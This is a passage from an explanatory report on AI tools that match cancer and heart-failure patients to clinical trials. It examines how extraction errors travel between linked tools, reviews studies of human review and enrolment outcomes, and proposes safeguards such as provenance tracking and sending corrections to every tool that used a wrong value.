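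The Stanford page notes that correcting one of these errors fixes the matches for every patient and trial that depended on it. Until then, the error affects all of those matches. Software that has misread a trial's age limit will turn away every 15-year-old from that trial until someone notices, just as the wrong stage turns the invented patient away from every stage IV trial. An error in a trial's criteria should be easier to notice than one in a patient's record, because staff can compare a few dozen trials with their translated criteria more easily than they can recheck thousands of records.

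The 57 cases suggest that, even when patient descriptions are short and tidy, reading them causes at least as much trouble as reading the trial. The cases don't show how often SATIR fails overall, because they exclude trials that both systems missed. SATIR also found 253 suitable matches that TrialGPT had missed.

Publicly available matchers can do far worse on real patients. *A prospective pragmatic evaluation of automatic trial matching tools* tested four of them on 157 consecutive patients at the Centre Léon Bérard, a French cancer hospital, in 2024. On average, a third of the trials the tools proposed were suitable, and they missed two thirds of the suitable trials. For 38% of patients, they proposed no trials. The most common error was about the type of gene variant a trial required.

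### What benchmarks leave out

Most published accuracy figures come from easier material than a hospital's records. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of matchers that use language models. They counted 16 that used only synthetic patient data, 14 that used real data and one that used both. The 16 seem to include some studies of real records with the identifying details removed, so somewhat fewer than 16 probably used only invented patients.

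Length is the most obvious difference. In the widely used Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) benchmarks, patient descriptions are about 110 words long in one year's set and 156 in another's. A 2018 benchmark with real records has about 2,000 words per patient, but only one set of 13 criteria. Patients in the Massive Bio study averaged about 41 pages, or roughly 17,000 words.

Short patient descriptions also leave out the conditions that produce wrong inputs. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* notes that benchmark records are internally consistent, while real ones repeat and contradict themselves. A patient described in a single paragraph has only one recorded stage, which is correct by definition. The invented patient's error could not occur in such a description, because it requires an old note, a newer biopsy and a tool that reads only one of them.

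Such a benchmark therefore measures a matcher's error rate only on correct input. The matcher in the earlier propagation example would have a 10% error rate on this benchmark, but it errs for 17.5% of patients when an extraction tool supplies their stages.

Some test patients fit their trials because of how researchers made or chose them. Abdallah and colleagues used a language model to invent 100 patients, each based on one trial's criteria, and their matcher ranked that trial first or second for 95 of them. This shows that the matcher can recognise a perfect fit, but perfect fits are rare in practice. They also tested 52 real patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, and 92% had a suitable trial among the top 20 suggestions. But they had chosen these patients from a group of 947 because their available data overlapped well with the criteria of the trials that doctors had assigned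 them. Patients with sparse records, whom a matcher is most likely to exclude wrongly, were therefore less likely to be tested.

In the 2022 TREC set, assessors judged 80% of patient-trial pairs irrelevant, 11% eligible and 9% ineligible despite a relevant condition. A matcher can therefore do well on much of the set by recognising the disease, without applying the finer criteria correctly. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* attributes about a quarter of its disagreements with TREC's reference answers to mistakes in those answers or to confusion between a relevant trial and one the patient can join.

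A matching system's score can depend greatly on the reference answers used to measure it. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge which trials would treat a patient's main complaint, the SATIR system found 80% of the suitable trials in a subset of the TREC data. It found 45% when measured against TREC's official answers. The two references define a suitable trial differently, so neither figure is simply wrong. SATIR beat TrialGPT by a wide margin on both, which makes the comparison between the systems more reliable than either percentage.

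### Effects on patients, staff and trials

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* points out that wrongly excluding a patient from a trial can deprive them of their only remaining treatment option. But its accuracy measures, like those of most studies, give a wrongful exclusion the same weight as a wrongly proposed match.

A patient who loses a trial match might not have received the experimental treatment anyway. CancerNetwork reports that fewer than 5% of adults with cancer take part in trials, and that travel, money and consent can all prevent a patient from joining after a match. The experimental treatment may also be no better than the usual one. The invented patient loses the chance to consider five trials, which matters less if standard treatment works well for her. The Massive Bio study doesn't show how much patients gain from better matching,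 because it did not measure enrolment or, as *Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes, benefit to patients.

Wrong proposals mainly waste staff time. If only a third of proposed trials are suitable, as at the Centre Léon Bérard, staff must check three on average to find one. Checking the invented patient's four stage III trials, at ten minutes each, would take 40 minutes and find no suitable trial. A wrong proposal can also hurt patients if it reaches them before anyone has checked it, because they may get their hopes up for a trial they can't join.

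The effect on the trial itself is harder to notice because it isn't visible in any single decision. In the Massive Bio study, the matcher's F1 score differed by about 7 points between white and Black patients, the largest gap between any groups. According to CancerNetwork, the study attributes this mainly to fragmented care histories and missing data rather than to bias in the model. F1 reflects both wrongful inclusions and wrongful exclusions, so the gap doesn't show how many more patients in one group the matcher wrongly excluded.

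Differences in record quality can skew a trial even if the software treats identical records the same way. In the earlier example, an eligible patient passed 82% of the time with a good record and 10% of the time with a poor one. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of eligible patients, but 10% of the first group and 30% of the second have poor records. The matcher would pass 75% of the first group and 60% of the second, so the second group would make up 45% of the matched patients instead of half.

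Outdated facts could also skew who joins a trial. A recorded stage is most likely to be out of date when the disease has just progressed, so a matcher that reads old stages would tend to exclude people whose cancer is advancing quickly. Randomisation would still make the comparison between treatments fair for those who joined, but the trial would show how well the treatment works in people with slower disease. Doctors might then give it to patients like the one in this example, even though the trial had included few of them.

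## What have studies of human review in AI trial matching found?

At Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, AI-triggered emails about clinical trials did not get more patients into trials, whether or not a person checked the emails first. A different tool at the health system Mass General Brigham nearly doubled enrolment in a heart failure trial. Other studies measured accuracy, staff time or the number of suitable trials found, rather than enrolment.

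### Emails to oncologists

*Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) followed 20,707 adults with solid tumours whose tumour DNA Dana-Farber had sequenced. Two AI models processed each new scan report. One estimated whether the cancer had progressed, and the other estimated how likely the patient was to start a new treatment within 30 days. If both scores passed their thresholds in the same week, the system emailed the patient's oncologist a list of trials that matched the tumour's genetic changes.

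The researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of the patients to the emails and the rest to no emails. Over about 17 months, 304 of 13,802 patients in the email group (2.20%) joined a treatment trial, compared with 140 of 6,905 in the control group (2.03%). The difference was 0.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.58).

For half of the email group, a research assistant read the patient's record before each email went out and withheld the email if the model was wrong or the patient had a common reason for being ineligible. The assistant withheld 269 of 1,158 emails (23%).

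| Reason for withholding the email | Emails |
|---|---|
| Cancer in the brain that was not under control | 96 |
| No measurable tumour | 76 |
| Model false positive | 46 |
| Patient had already started a new treatment | 30 |
| Patient too unwell for most trials | 15 |
| Patient in hospice care | 11 |
| More than one primary cancer | 3 |

(The reasons add up to 277, presumably because a few emails had more than one.) Model mistakes accounted for only 4% of the emails checked. Most of the assistant's work was applying criteria that the models had not used.

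Enrolment did not differ between patients whose emails were checked and those whose emails weren't. Oncologists didn't find the checked emails more accurate either. When surveyed, they said the patient was likely to change treatment, or already had, for 81% of checked emails and 84% of unchecked ones. They responded to only 12% of emails, so the survey is weak evidence.

The assistant could withhold an email but could not add a patient whom the models had missed. This check could therefore raise enrolment only indirectly, for example if oncologists became more attentive once they received fewer irrelevant emails.

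### Treatment changes that the models missed

The models read 38,573 scan reports during the trial. In 3,660 cases, the patient had a plan for new drug treatment within 30 days of the report. The system's sensitivity for these was 52% and its specificity was 90%, which gives these approximate numbers:

| | New treatment within 30 days | No new treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 3,500 | 5,400 |
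| Not flagged | 1,750 | 31,400 | 33,150 |

About 1,750 reports that preceded a treatment change therefore went unflagged, and the assistant had no email to check for them. The group with checked emails made up a third of the trial's patients. If it also had a third of the unflagged reports, it had about 580, compared with the 46 false positives that the assistant removed.

These figures are for reports rather than patients, so someone with three scans before a treatment change could have two unflagged reports and still trigger an email with the third. Patients also change treatment because of side effects, which a scan can't show. But an email also required signs of progression, so some flagged reports may not have led to one.

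The table also shows that about 65% of flagged reports did not lead to a new treatment within 30 days, although the assistant called only 4% of the emails false positives. The assistant judged whether the patient's record supported the email, whereas the 65% figure is based on whether a new treatment followed. An oncologist may reasonably wait if a tumour is growing slowly. When oncologists disagreed with an email, it was usually because a scan showed mixed, unclear or slow changes.

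### What the Dana-Farber result rules out

Mazor and colleagues expected 7.5% of control patients who had a scan to enrol, and designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9.1%, but only 5.1% enrolled. The main comparison also included the 60% of patients who had no scan during the trial. These patients could never trigger an email, so including them dilutes any effect. An increase of 0.58 percentage points, the top of the confidence interval, would still raise enrolment by more than a quarter.

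It is more informative to compare only the 2,127 patients whom the models flagged as ready for a trial, because the models flagged patients the same way in both groups. Among these patients, 18.1% of the group with emails enrolled, compared with 18.5% of the group without them. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.0 percentage points lower with the emails to 3.0 points higher, so the emails probably did not raise enrolment by more than about 3 points.

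One result favoured the emails. Among patients who started a new drug treatment, 27.5% of the email group consented to a trial, compared with 23.3% of the control group. But this was one of many comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for that. The difference in enrolment among the same patients was smaller (22.7% against 20.1%) and could easily be due to chance.

### Why a match may not lead to enrolment

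Mazor and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Oncologists at a large research centre probably know the trials in their own specialty already. The emails covered only trials aimed at particular genetic changes, and arrived two or three days after the scan. In an earlier pilot, the team found that some matched patients had already changed treatment or decided to stay on their current one. Other patients did not meet the trial's non-genetic criteria, or the trial was full.

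Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), who run trials and build matching tools at a cancer centre in Jerusalem, argue in *From matching to facilitation* that matching accuracy is no longer a primary bottleneck. They say the consent discussion alone takes 60 to 90 minutes, while an appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients may also fear randomisation, prefer the certainty of standard treatment or have nobody to bring them to extra visits. Yaacov and colleagues propose using AI to check whether a trial site has appointments, estimate the patient's travel, prepare the referral and write plain-language summaries of the trial.

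Those obstacles are plausible, but the Dana-Farber trial is weak evidence that matching is already accurate enough. The emails matched patients mainly on genetics, and the system flagged only about half of the reports that preceded a treatment change. A more accurate system might have found patients whom the oncologists had overlooked. Yaacov and colleagues accept that the trial tested one way of delivering information and can't rule out other information problems.

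### When AI screening raised enrolment

Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a randomised test of RECTIFIER, a tool that uses a language model to check health records against a trial's criteria. In one group, RECTIFIER screened the records and staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients it flagged as eligible. In the other, staff screened the charts themselves. Patient navigators then phoned the eligible patients without knowing which method had found them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the size of each group, and HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives the percentages found eligible and enrolled.

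| | RECTIFIER, then staff | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Share of eligible patients who enrolled | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The additional patients seem to have been about as willing to join as the others, so finding more of them led to more enrolments. The phone calls may partly explain the contrast with Dana-Farber. Each eligible patient was due a call about one specific trial, whereas the Dana-Farber emails gave busy oncologists a list and left the next step to them.

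RECTIFIER's advantage was probably speed more than accuracy. Because the groups were random, they should have contained similar numbers of eligible patients. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) reports that in an earlier test, RECTIFIER's sensitivity was 92.3% and study staff's was 90.1%. That two-point gap can't explain why staff found 174 fewer patients. More likely, they reviewed fewer charts in the time available. If so, a hospital with enough staff to review every chart would gain less from the tool.

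This was flag-only review. If RECTIFIER's sensitivity was again 92.3% and the reviewers made no mistakes, the tool would have wrongly rejected about 38 eligible patients, a small loss compared with the 174 extra patients.

The size of the effect on enrolment is uncertain because only 54 people enrolled in total. By a rough calculation, the true enrolment rate with RECTIFIER could be anywhere from slightly higher than with staff alone to about three times as high. Mass General Brigham discloses that three of the researchers hold equity in the company AIwithCare.

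### Accuracy on individual criteria

Another randomised trial used past records of cancer patients to compare research staff who had AI help with staff who didn't. Parikh, an Emory University oncologist who co-led the trial, reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that accuracy was 76% with AI and 71% without it. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, AI alone was less accurate than staff alone, so staff with AI help did better than either.

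The final results differ from the 2024 interim results. The interim report, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, describes a trial with 13 common eligibility criteria and enough statistical power to assess time savings. Clinical Trials Arena reports the interim figures, which cover 74 patients.

| | Interim | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of staff with AI | 78.7% | 76% |
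| Accuracy of staff alone | 76.7% | 71% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 63.5% | Lower than staff alone |
| Time per chart with AI | 34.1 minutes, faster than without AI | About 37 minutes, nearly the same as without AI |

The interim results suggested that AI saved time but made little difference to accuracy. In the final results, the time saving had disappeared and the gain in accuracy had grown from 2 points to about 5. Qian cites Guido and colleagues for a randomised finding that staff using AI were as accurate as those reviewing manually and took substantially less time. This is probably the interim result, since Guido is one of Parikh's co-authors, and the final result doesn't support it.

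The effect of AI also varied widely between criteria. With AI, staff interpreted biomarkers (measurable features of a tumour, such as gene changes) correctly 91% of the time, compared with 81% without it. They also did better with AI on cancer stage, the fact that is wrong in the invented patient's record, but worse on ECOG performance status, a scale of how well a patient copes with daily life. The AI may have done poorly on performance status because a reader may have to infer it from remarks about walking or work, whereas a laboratory report usually states a biomarker outright.

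Parikh describes staff trusting the AI both too much and too little. When the AI was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff without it, which is the same automation bias seen in experiments on diagnosis. When the AI was right but staff were sceptical, they rejected some of its correct answers, so staff and AI together did worse than the AI alone.

The interim figures give a rough lower limit on the share of the AI's errors that staff corrected. The AI alone was wrong in 36.5% of judgements, and staff using it were wrong in 21.3%. By the formula for reviewed error, staff must have caught at least about 42% of the AI's errors, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If they wrongly changed 10% of its correct answers, they must have caught about 59% of its errors. Telling staff to trust the AI less would probably lead them to correct more of its errors but also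 to wrongly change more of its correct answers, so it might help with performance status and do harm with biomarkers. A hospital could instead show staff the AI's answers only for the criteria where those answers help.

Parikh suggests that AI saved no time because staff spent less time searching and more time checking the AI's work, which may help prevent over-reliance. But time per chart doesn't measure how carefully staff checked, and they still followed the AI when it was badly wrong about some criteria.

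He also estimates that the gain in accuracy could let a busy cancer centre screen 10 to 20 more patients a week. The study did not test this, since it used old records and nobody offered those patients a place in a trial. Mendel.ai, an AI company, funded the work but had no role in its design or analysis, according to Winship Cancer Institute.

### How much time review takes

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York reports far larger time savings. In *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues (2025) tested the center's matcher, MSK-MATCH, on past records of 731 patients and six breast cancer trials. MSK-MATCH settled 61.9% of cases by itself and passed the other 38.1% to a person, with a form already filled in with explanations from the source text. Reviewing one of these cases took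 43 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for ordinary screening.

By those figures, staff would spend 27 minutes on 100 cases instead of about 33 hours. The whole process was 98.6% accurate, with a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%. Each patient had about 121 documents on average, so a reviewer who finishes in 43 seconds is checking the AI's explanation and perhaps the passages it cites, rather than rereading the record. Parikh's reviewers took about 37 minutes per chart with AI help. The tasks differ, but a hospital can't expect reviews to take 43 seconds if it also wants staff to look for facts the AI left out.

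Unlike flag-only review, this process does not automatically drop patients who seem ineligible when their cases need a second look. Its weakness is that the matcher can be confident and wrong. If a matcher like this saw only the invented patient's first note, it might classify her as stage III without sending her case for human review.

TrialGPT 2.0 also saved time in a test at the US National Cancer Institute. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* reports that two clinicians each judged 100 patients against nine trials, with AI help for half of the patients. With AI help, the average time per patient fell from 130 seconds to 58. These figures cover only the time spent deciding about trials, not reading about the patient, which AI help might not shorten.

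Agreement with the reference labels was almost the same with help (94.0%) as without it (94.2%), and was 89.0% for the AI alone. The clinicians' own labels contributed to the reference, which favours them in the comparison with the AI. The most serious errors changed more than the average did:

| Serious error | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended a trial that was a poor fit | 14 | 1 | 8 |
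| Rated a highly recommended trial as a poor fit | 2 | 4 | 3 |

AI help nearly eliminated bad recommendations. Wrongful rejections rose from 2 to 4, out of 118 patient-trial pairs that deserved a strong recommendation. Later checks are likely to catch a bad recommendation but unlikely to revisit a rejected trial, so the increase is worth watching even though it could easily be chance.

*Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports that in the Massive Bio evaluation of 3,804 patients, median screening time fell from about 120 minutes to 30, including human review. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of the 23,912 matches the system proposed (75%).

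### Trials that clinicians had not found

From February to July 2026, TrialGPT 2.0 was also used in routine work at the University of Illinois Cancer Center. For 27 cases, clinicians searched for trials in their usual way while TrialGPT 2.0 ran a separate search using the same case summary. The centre's precision oncology tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss individual patients and look for treatments suited to their tumours, then reviewed both lists and chose which trials to recommend.

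The board chose 54 trials. TrialGPT 2.0 alone had found 37 of them, the clinicians alone had found 9, and both had found the other 8. For 10 patients, the board accepted none of the trials from the clinicians' search but recommended at least one from TrialGPT 2.0, which raised the number of patients with a recommended trial from 11 to 21.

Because the clinicians did their own search, the board could see trials that the software had missed, which reviewing only the trials it flagged would not have revealed. The board couldn't see trials that both searches had missed, but their number can be roughly estimated from the overlap between the searches, as ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two counts. TrialGPT 2.0 found 8 of the clinicians' 17 trials, or 47%. If the two searches were independent, the 45 trials it found would also be about 47% of all suitable trials.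 That would make about 96 in total, including about 42 that neither search found. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on an overlap of only 8 trials, and it would be too high if the software and the clinicians tended to find different kinds of trial.

The board's clinicians also recommended few of the trials for which patients were eligible. Of the software's 339 proposals, they considered 12 ineligible and recommended 45. They passed over the other 282 for reasons such as a better standard treatment, weak evidence for the biomarker or a patient too frail for an intensive regimen. Someone therefore had to read seven or eight proposals for each one recommended.

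In three cases, all of the recommended trials came from the clinicians alone. One of these patients had received chemotherapy when doctors mistakenly believed that the lung tumours had spread from another cancer. The chemotherapy was recorded accurately, but TrialGPT 2.0 counted it as earlier treatment and excluded the patient from a trial for people who had had none. The clinicians realised that the misdiagnosis had left the lung cancer itself effectively untreated.

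A separate search protects less against error when both searches start from the same wrong fact. The case summaries averaged 168 words. If the invented patient's summary wrongly listed her cancer as stage III, TrialGPT 2.0 and the clinicians could both look for stage III trials, and their agreement would seem reassuring. Her oncologist could correct the mistake at the meeting, but only if they noticed it in the summary.

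### From better matching to enrolment

The studies measured different points between reading a record and joining a trial.

| Study | What reviewers did | Criterion accuracy | Patients or trials found | Staff time | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana-Farber emails | Checked half of the emails before sending | No | No | No | No clear difference |
| Emory prescreening trial | Judged criteria with or without AI | 76% against 71% | No | No saving | No |
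| RECTIFIER | Checked charts the AI accepted | Only in an earlier test | 458 against 284 patients | Not reported | 35 against 19 patients |
| MSK-MATCH | Decided cases the AI did not settle | No, but 98.6% on whole patients | No | 43 seconds against 20 minutes | No |
| TrialGPT 2.0 at the tumour board | Searched separately, then chose from both lists | No | 54 trials against 17 | No | No |

The figures aren't interchangeable. Errors on separate criteria add up, so 76% accuracy on individual criteria would mean poor accuracy on whole patients, and 98.6% on whole patients implies much better judgement of each criterion. Recommending more trials may not raise enrolment by a similar amount, because a patient can join only so many trials and may decline them all. Liu, Gong and colleagues found in *Improving Identification and Enrollment in HR+/HER2− Breast Cancer Trials* that better identification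 of patients did not bring proportional increases in consent or enrolment.

A large improvement in matching can produce a small change in enrolment. Suppose a matcher finds 90% of eligible patients instead of 70%. If 18% of the patients it finds enrol (about the rate among flagged patients at Dana-Farber) and none of those it misses do, enrolment would rise from 12.6 to 16.2 per 100 eligible patients. A study would need about 1,500 eligible patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Of more than 20,000 patients across both groups at Dana-Farber, the models flagged only 2,127 as ready for a trial.

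## How can linked tools be built so that errors are found and corrected?

To recover the invented patient's five stage IV trials, a person or program has to compare her recorded stage with the biopsy report, correct the stage and run the trial matcher again. Other safeguards can show where to look or help with different kinds of error. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from financial documents and synthetic patients, not from linked tools in a working hospital.

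| Safeguard | Effect on the misread stage | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Store where a fact came from and who checked it | Shows that "III" comes from a note older than the biopsy | Prototypes only |
| Pass on uncertainty | Little, because the note clearly says stage III | Tested for choosing which answers to review, not for passing between clinical tools |
| Treat missing information as unknown | None, because the field is not blank | Synthetic patients |
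| Recheck decisive facts against the source | Corrects the stage, if the check includes the biopsy report | Financial documents |
| Send corrections to every tool that used the old value | Lets the matcher find the stage IV trials | Financial documents, where about a third of corrections got lost |

### Recording where a fact came from

Provenance is a record of where information came from and who or what has checked it. The invented patient's stage field holds only "III". With provenance, it would also show that the extraction tool took the stage from the oncologist's first note, written a week before the biopsy, and that nobody had checked it.

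The stage would still be wrong, but a matcher could compare the date of the note with that of her latest pathology report and flag the stage for review before using it. Unless the matcher's developer builds this in, provenance helps only a coordinator who opens her record, and a coordinator has no reason to do that for trials the matcher has ruled out.

The tool also has to cite the exact place in the source where it found a figure. *MetaRigor* (2026), which tests AI systems that review medical evidence, describes a system that extracted the wrong death counts from a trial of a procedure for removing blood clots. It took deaths in hospital (42 of 178 patients versus 44 of 174) when it needed deaths within 90 days (68 of 177 versus 71 of 171). Both sets of figures were in the trial's original report, so a link to the report alone would have made the wrong ones look well supported.

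A mark showing that someone has checked a fact can also mislead. If 5% of recorded cancer stages are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 1% of the stages marked as checked are still wrong. If reviewers catch only 40%, 3% are still wrong. The invented patient's oncologist did record stage III, so the mark "confirmed by a doctor" would be true, but the matcher would still look for the wrong trials. The mark should therefore include who checked the stage, when, and against which document.

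Existing prototypes keep some of this information. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a matcher that logs which model and which version of its instructions produced each assessment. A hospital could use the log to find every assessment from a faulty version. The system can't yet take a reviewer to the report and page a fact came from, but Leach and colleagues plan to add this feature. Wójcik and colleagues want inspectors at trial sites to be able to reconstruct what data the model used, what it produced, who reviewed the output, whether they changed or rejected it, and what entered the trial's documents.

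### Uncertain and missing information

An extraction tool could pass on its probability estimate instead of a yes or no. A matcher could then flag for human review any patient whose estimated chance of metastasis was between, say, 10% and 90%, including the patient with a 55% chance in the earlier example. This works only if the estimates are well calibrated. Passing on estimates would do little for the invented patient, because a tool that reads only her first note would give stage III a high probability.

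A tool should record missing information as unknown, because a later tool can respond to a gap but not to an error that looks normal. In the example from *MetaRigor*, another system gave no number of deaths for the 90-day result, and the next step, which rates the risk of bias, marked the result "not assessed". The result from the system that supplied the wrong number of deaths got the same rating as the correct figures.

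Leach and colleagues' clinical trial matcher has four categories: eligible now, possibly eligible in future, not eligible, and more information needed. For one synthetic patient with pancreatic cancer, it flagged a need for imaging details because the trial excluded tumours that had invaded the stomach. Experts had not yet reviewed the matcher's results on real patients.

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes software that requests missing information when a patient's eligibility for a trial is unclear. A language model extracts seven facts from a description of a patient with pancreatic cancer, including age, blood test results and how well the patient copes with daily life. Fixed rules then class the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. If the case is ambiguous, TrialTriage emails the trial's investigator for the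 missing facts and applies the rules again to the reply. If there is no answer, it sends a reminder after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48 hours.

TrialTriage classified all 90 test cases correctly, but the cases were much easier than real records. Language models wrote them, in two or three sentences each, from the same seven criteria that the rules use. Kern also corrected the rules during testing, because they recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". The final result includes the cases that exposed this fault.

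Kern tried the email exchange on only six ambiguous cases and played the investigator himself. He supplied the missing facts for four, which the software then classed as eligible. For the other two he replied that he had no data, and they stayed ambiguous. Busy investigators may be less helpful. Kern cites studies in which 20–25% of prescreened patients could not be classified, which would mean 200 to 250 questions for every 1,000 patients. Dana-Farber's oncologists responded to only 12% of the emails they received about trials.

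An "ambiguous" category can also help when people do the screening. Five experienced reviewers classified 30 of Kern's cases and made five errors in 150 judgements. In two of those errors, a reviewer decided a case that should have been left open, once by rejecting a patient whose bilirubin result was missing.

TrialTriage would not have queried the hypothetical patient's stage, because it queries only facts that are missing or unclear. A better rule for her case would also treat a stage as unclear if two documents disagree about it, or if a pathology report is newer than the document that gave the stage.

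### Where to put limited review

Some facts, such as cancer stage and earlier treatment, determine eligibility for many trials. A hospital with little staff time can check these facts before matching, check the proposed matches afterwards, or do some of both.

The figures below are illustrative and assume 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a wrong stage, and reviewers who catch 80% of the stage errors they see. The middle column also assumes that 300 patients have a pathology or scan report newer than the source of their stage, and that 35 of the 50 patients with a wrong stage are among them.

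| | Check every stage | Check stages with a newer report | Check proposed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items to check | 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| Minutes per item | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Staff time | 33 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| Stage errors corrected before matching | 40 | 28 | None |
| Wrongly excluded patients found | Those whose stage is corrected | Those whose stage is corrected | None |

Checking every stage takes less time than checking the matches and can prevent wrongful exclusions. Checking only the stages with a newer report corrects fewer errors in total but more than twice as many per hour. It works only if the hospital has stored the date of each stage's source. This narrower check would include the invented patient.

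The result depends heavily on the assumption that a reviewer can check a stage in two minutes. If the reviewer has to work out the stage from several reports and needs more than three minutes, checking every stage takes longer than checking the matches. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 0.5% of the 950 correct stages, they add about five errors to the ten they miss.

The hospital still has to check proposed matches before anyone enrols, because some stages will remain wrong, the matcher can misjudge other criteria, and the patient's condition may have changed since the last note. Under Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials, the investigator has to determine eligibility and can't delegate that to software. Wójcik and colleagues say that enrolling an ineligible participant is a major protocol deviation.

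An experiment outside medicine supports checking early. Singh and Pawar also compared checks at different points in their chain of four AI agents, using a program that matched numbers against reference values to find the wrong figures they had planted.

| Where the program checked | Wrong figures left in the final report |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% |
| After every agent that passed on its work | 16.2% |

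The first check alone detected 75.4% of the wrong figures and all three together detected 76.9%, so the later checks added very little. This comparison somewhat understates the value of late checking, because no agent remained to correct the errors that the final check detected. A hospital can correct a stage after a late check and run the matcher again. It also has no list of correct stages to compare against, so its early checks would probably catch fewer errors than the program did.

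Checking with a second AI model can't replace checking against the source document. Singh and Pawar also asked five models to find the wrong figures right after the first step, without access to the correct ones. The models found between 51% and 87% of the wrong figures. They did worse on dollar amounts than on percentages because an altered amount often still looked reasonable. A wrong clinical detail, such as "Stage III", can also look reasonable.

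### Sending corrections to every tool

If a coordinator corrects the invented patient's stage, a risk score, a summary and the matcher's list of results may still be based on the extraction tool's old output. The hospital needs to know which outputs used the old value so that it can rerun or withdraw them. It should keep the old value, marked as replaced, so that staff can later understand why the matcher proposed stage III trials.

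Sending corrections back to earlier tools would also make checking matches more useful. The coordinator in the running example rejects four stage III trials after reading the biopsy report. If the reason for rejection were used to correct the stage field and trigger a new search, the five stage IV trials would appear. But a patient whose wrong stage produced no matches would never reach the coordinator, so early checks would still be necessary.

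A tool may receive a correction and still not use it. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the program caught 266 wrong figures and passed on a note with the correction. In 87 of those cases (33%), the next agent left out the wrong figure but did not include the right one. The reports' average score for internal consistency was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 when the program checked only at the end. A hospital should therefore confirm that the new value has reached each tool and changed its output.

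TrialTriage reads patient data but never writes to the health record, so it can't put its own mistakes there. But an investigator's answer about a patient also stays in TrialTriage, and other tools keep using the old information. If TrialTriage could write directly to the record, wrong answers would spread as quickly as correct ones. A sensible compromise is to send the answer to a clinician as a proposed correction, with the supporting document attached.

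Corrections also need to arrive quickly. A correction sent out only in a monthly data update could reach every tool and still be too late for the hypothetical patient if she has already started chemotherapy.

### Testing the whole chain

A hospital can measure how far errors travel by planting some in test copies of patient records. Suppose it takes 100 patients with confirmed stage IV lung cancer and runs the matcher three times, with these invented results:

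| Run | Suitable trials proposed |
|---|---|
| Correct stages | 420 |
| Every stage changed to III | 40 |
| Stages corrected and matcher run again | 400 |

The wrong stage removes 380 suitable trials, or 90% of those the matcher had found. Correcting it brings back all but 20, which may mean the matcher is also using an old summary that still lists stage III. If staff review the second run in their usual way, the hospital can also count how many planted errors they correct.

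Changing the stage field tests only the link between that field and the matcher. To test the extraction tool as well, the hospital should plant the conditions that cause errors, such as an early note that lists stage III and a later biopsy that shows spread to the liver. It should also vary the wording of the test cases. Kern found the "pancreatic cancer" fault only when another language model wrote some of them.

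Planted errors show what happens after an error. To estimate how often errors occur, staff need to read the full records of a random sample of patients the matcher rejected. If they read 300 and find no eligible patient, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected patients were eligible. Among 9,000 rejected patients, that could still be 90 people. Staff could find more errors per hour by reading the records of patients who failed only one criterion, but that sample would not give the overall rate.

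The results may show that errors passed between tools aren't the main problem. In a second part of the *CoCoReviewBench* pipeline, only about 3% of the later step's errors came from cases with faulty input. A hospital with a similar result would gain more from improving the later step than from checking its input.

The hospital has to repeat the test whenever any tool in the chain changes. The main evaluation of TrialGPT 2.0 used the model GPT-4.1, but *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* notes that developers can replace the model and calls for continued monitoring and local revalidation. An update to an upstream tool can break a downstream tool that has not changed. For example, if a new version of the extraction tool wrote "3" instead of "III", the matcher might treat the stage as missing.

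Wójcik and colleagues recommend running a new tool alongside the existing process first, so that its mistakes don't affect the trial. They also want sites to set the passing score before the test and decide in advance what would make them withdraw the tool. Nobody has validated their proposed framework.

### Who answers for the joined system

Both vendors' tools can pass their own tests even though the invented patient is wrongly excluded from stage IV trials. If the first vendor checks its tool's output against the note the tool read, "III" is correct, and the second vendor's matcher is correct to exclude a stage III patient from those trials. The error comes from connecting the tools without checking whether the stage was up to date.

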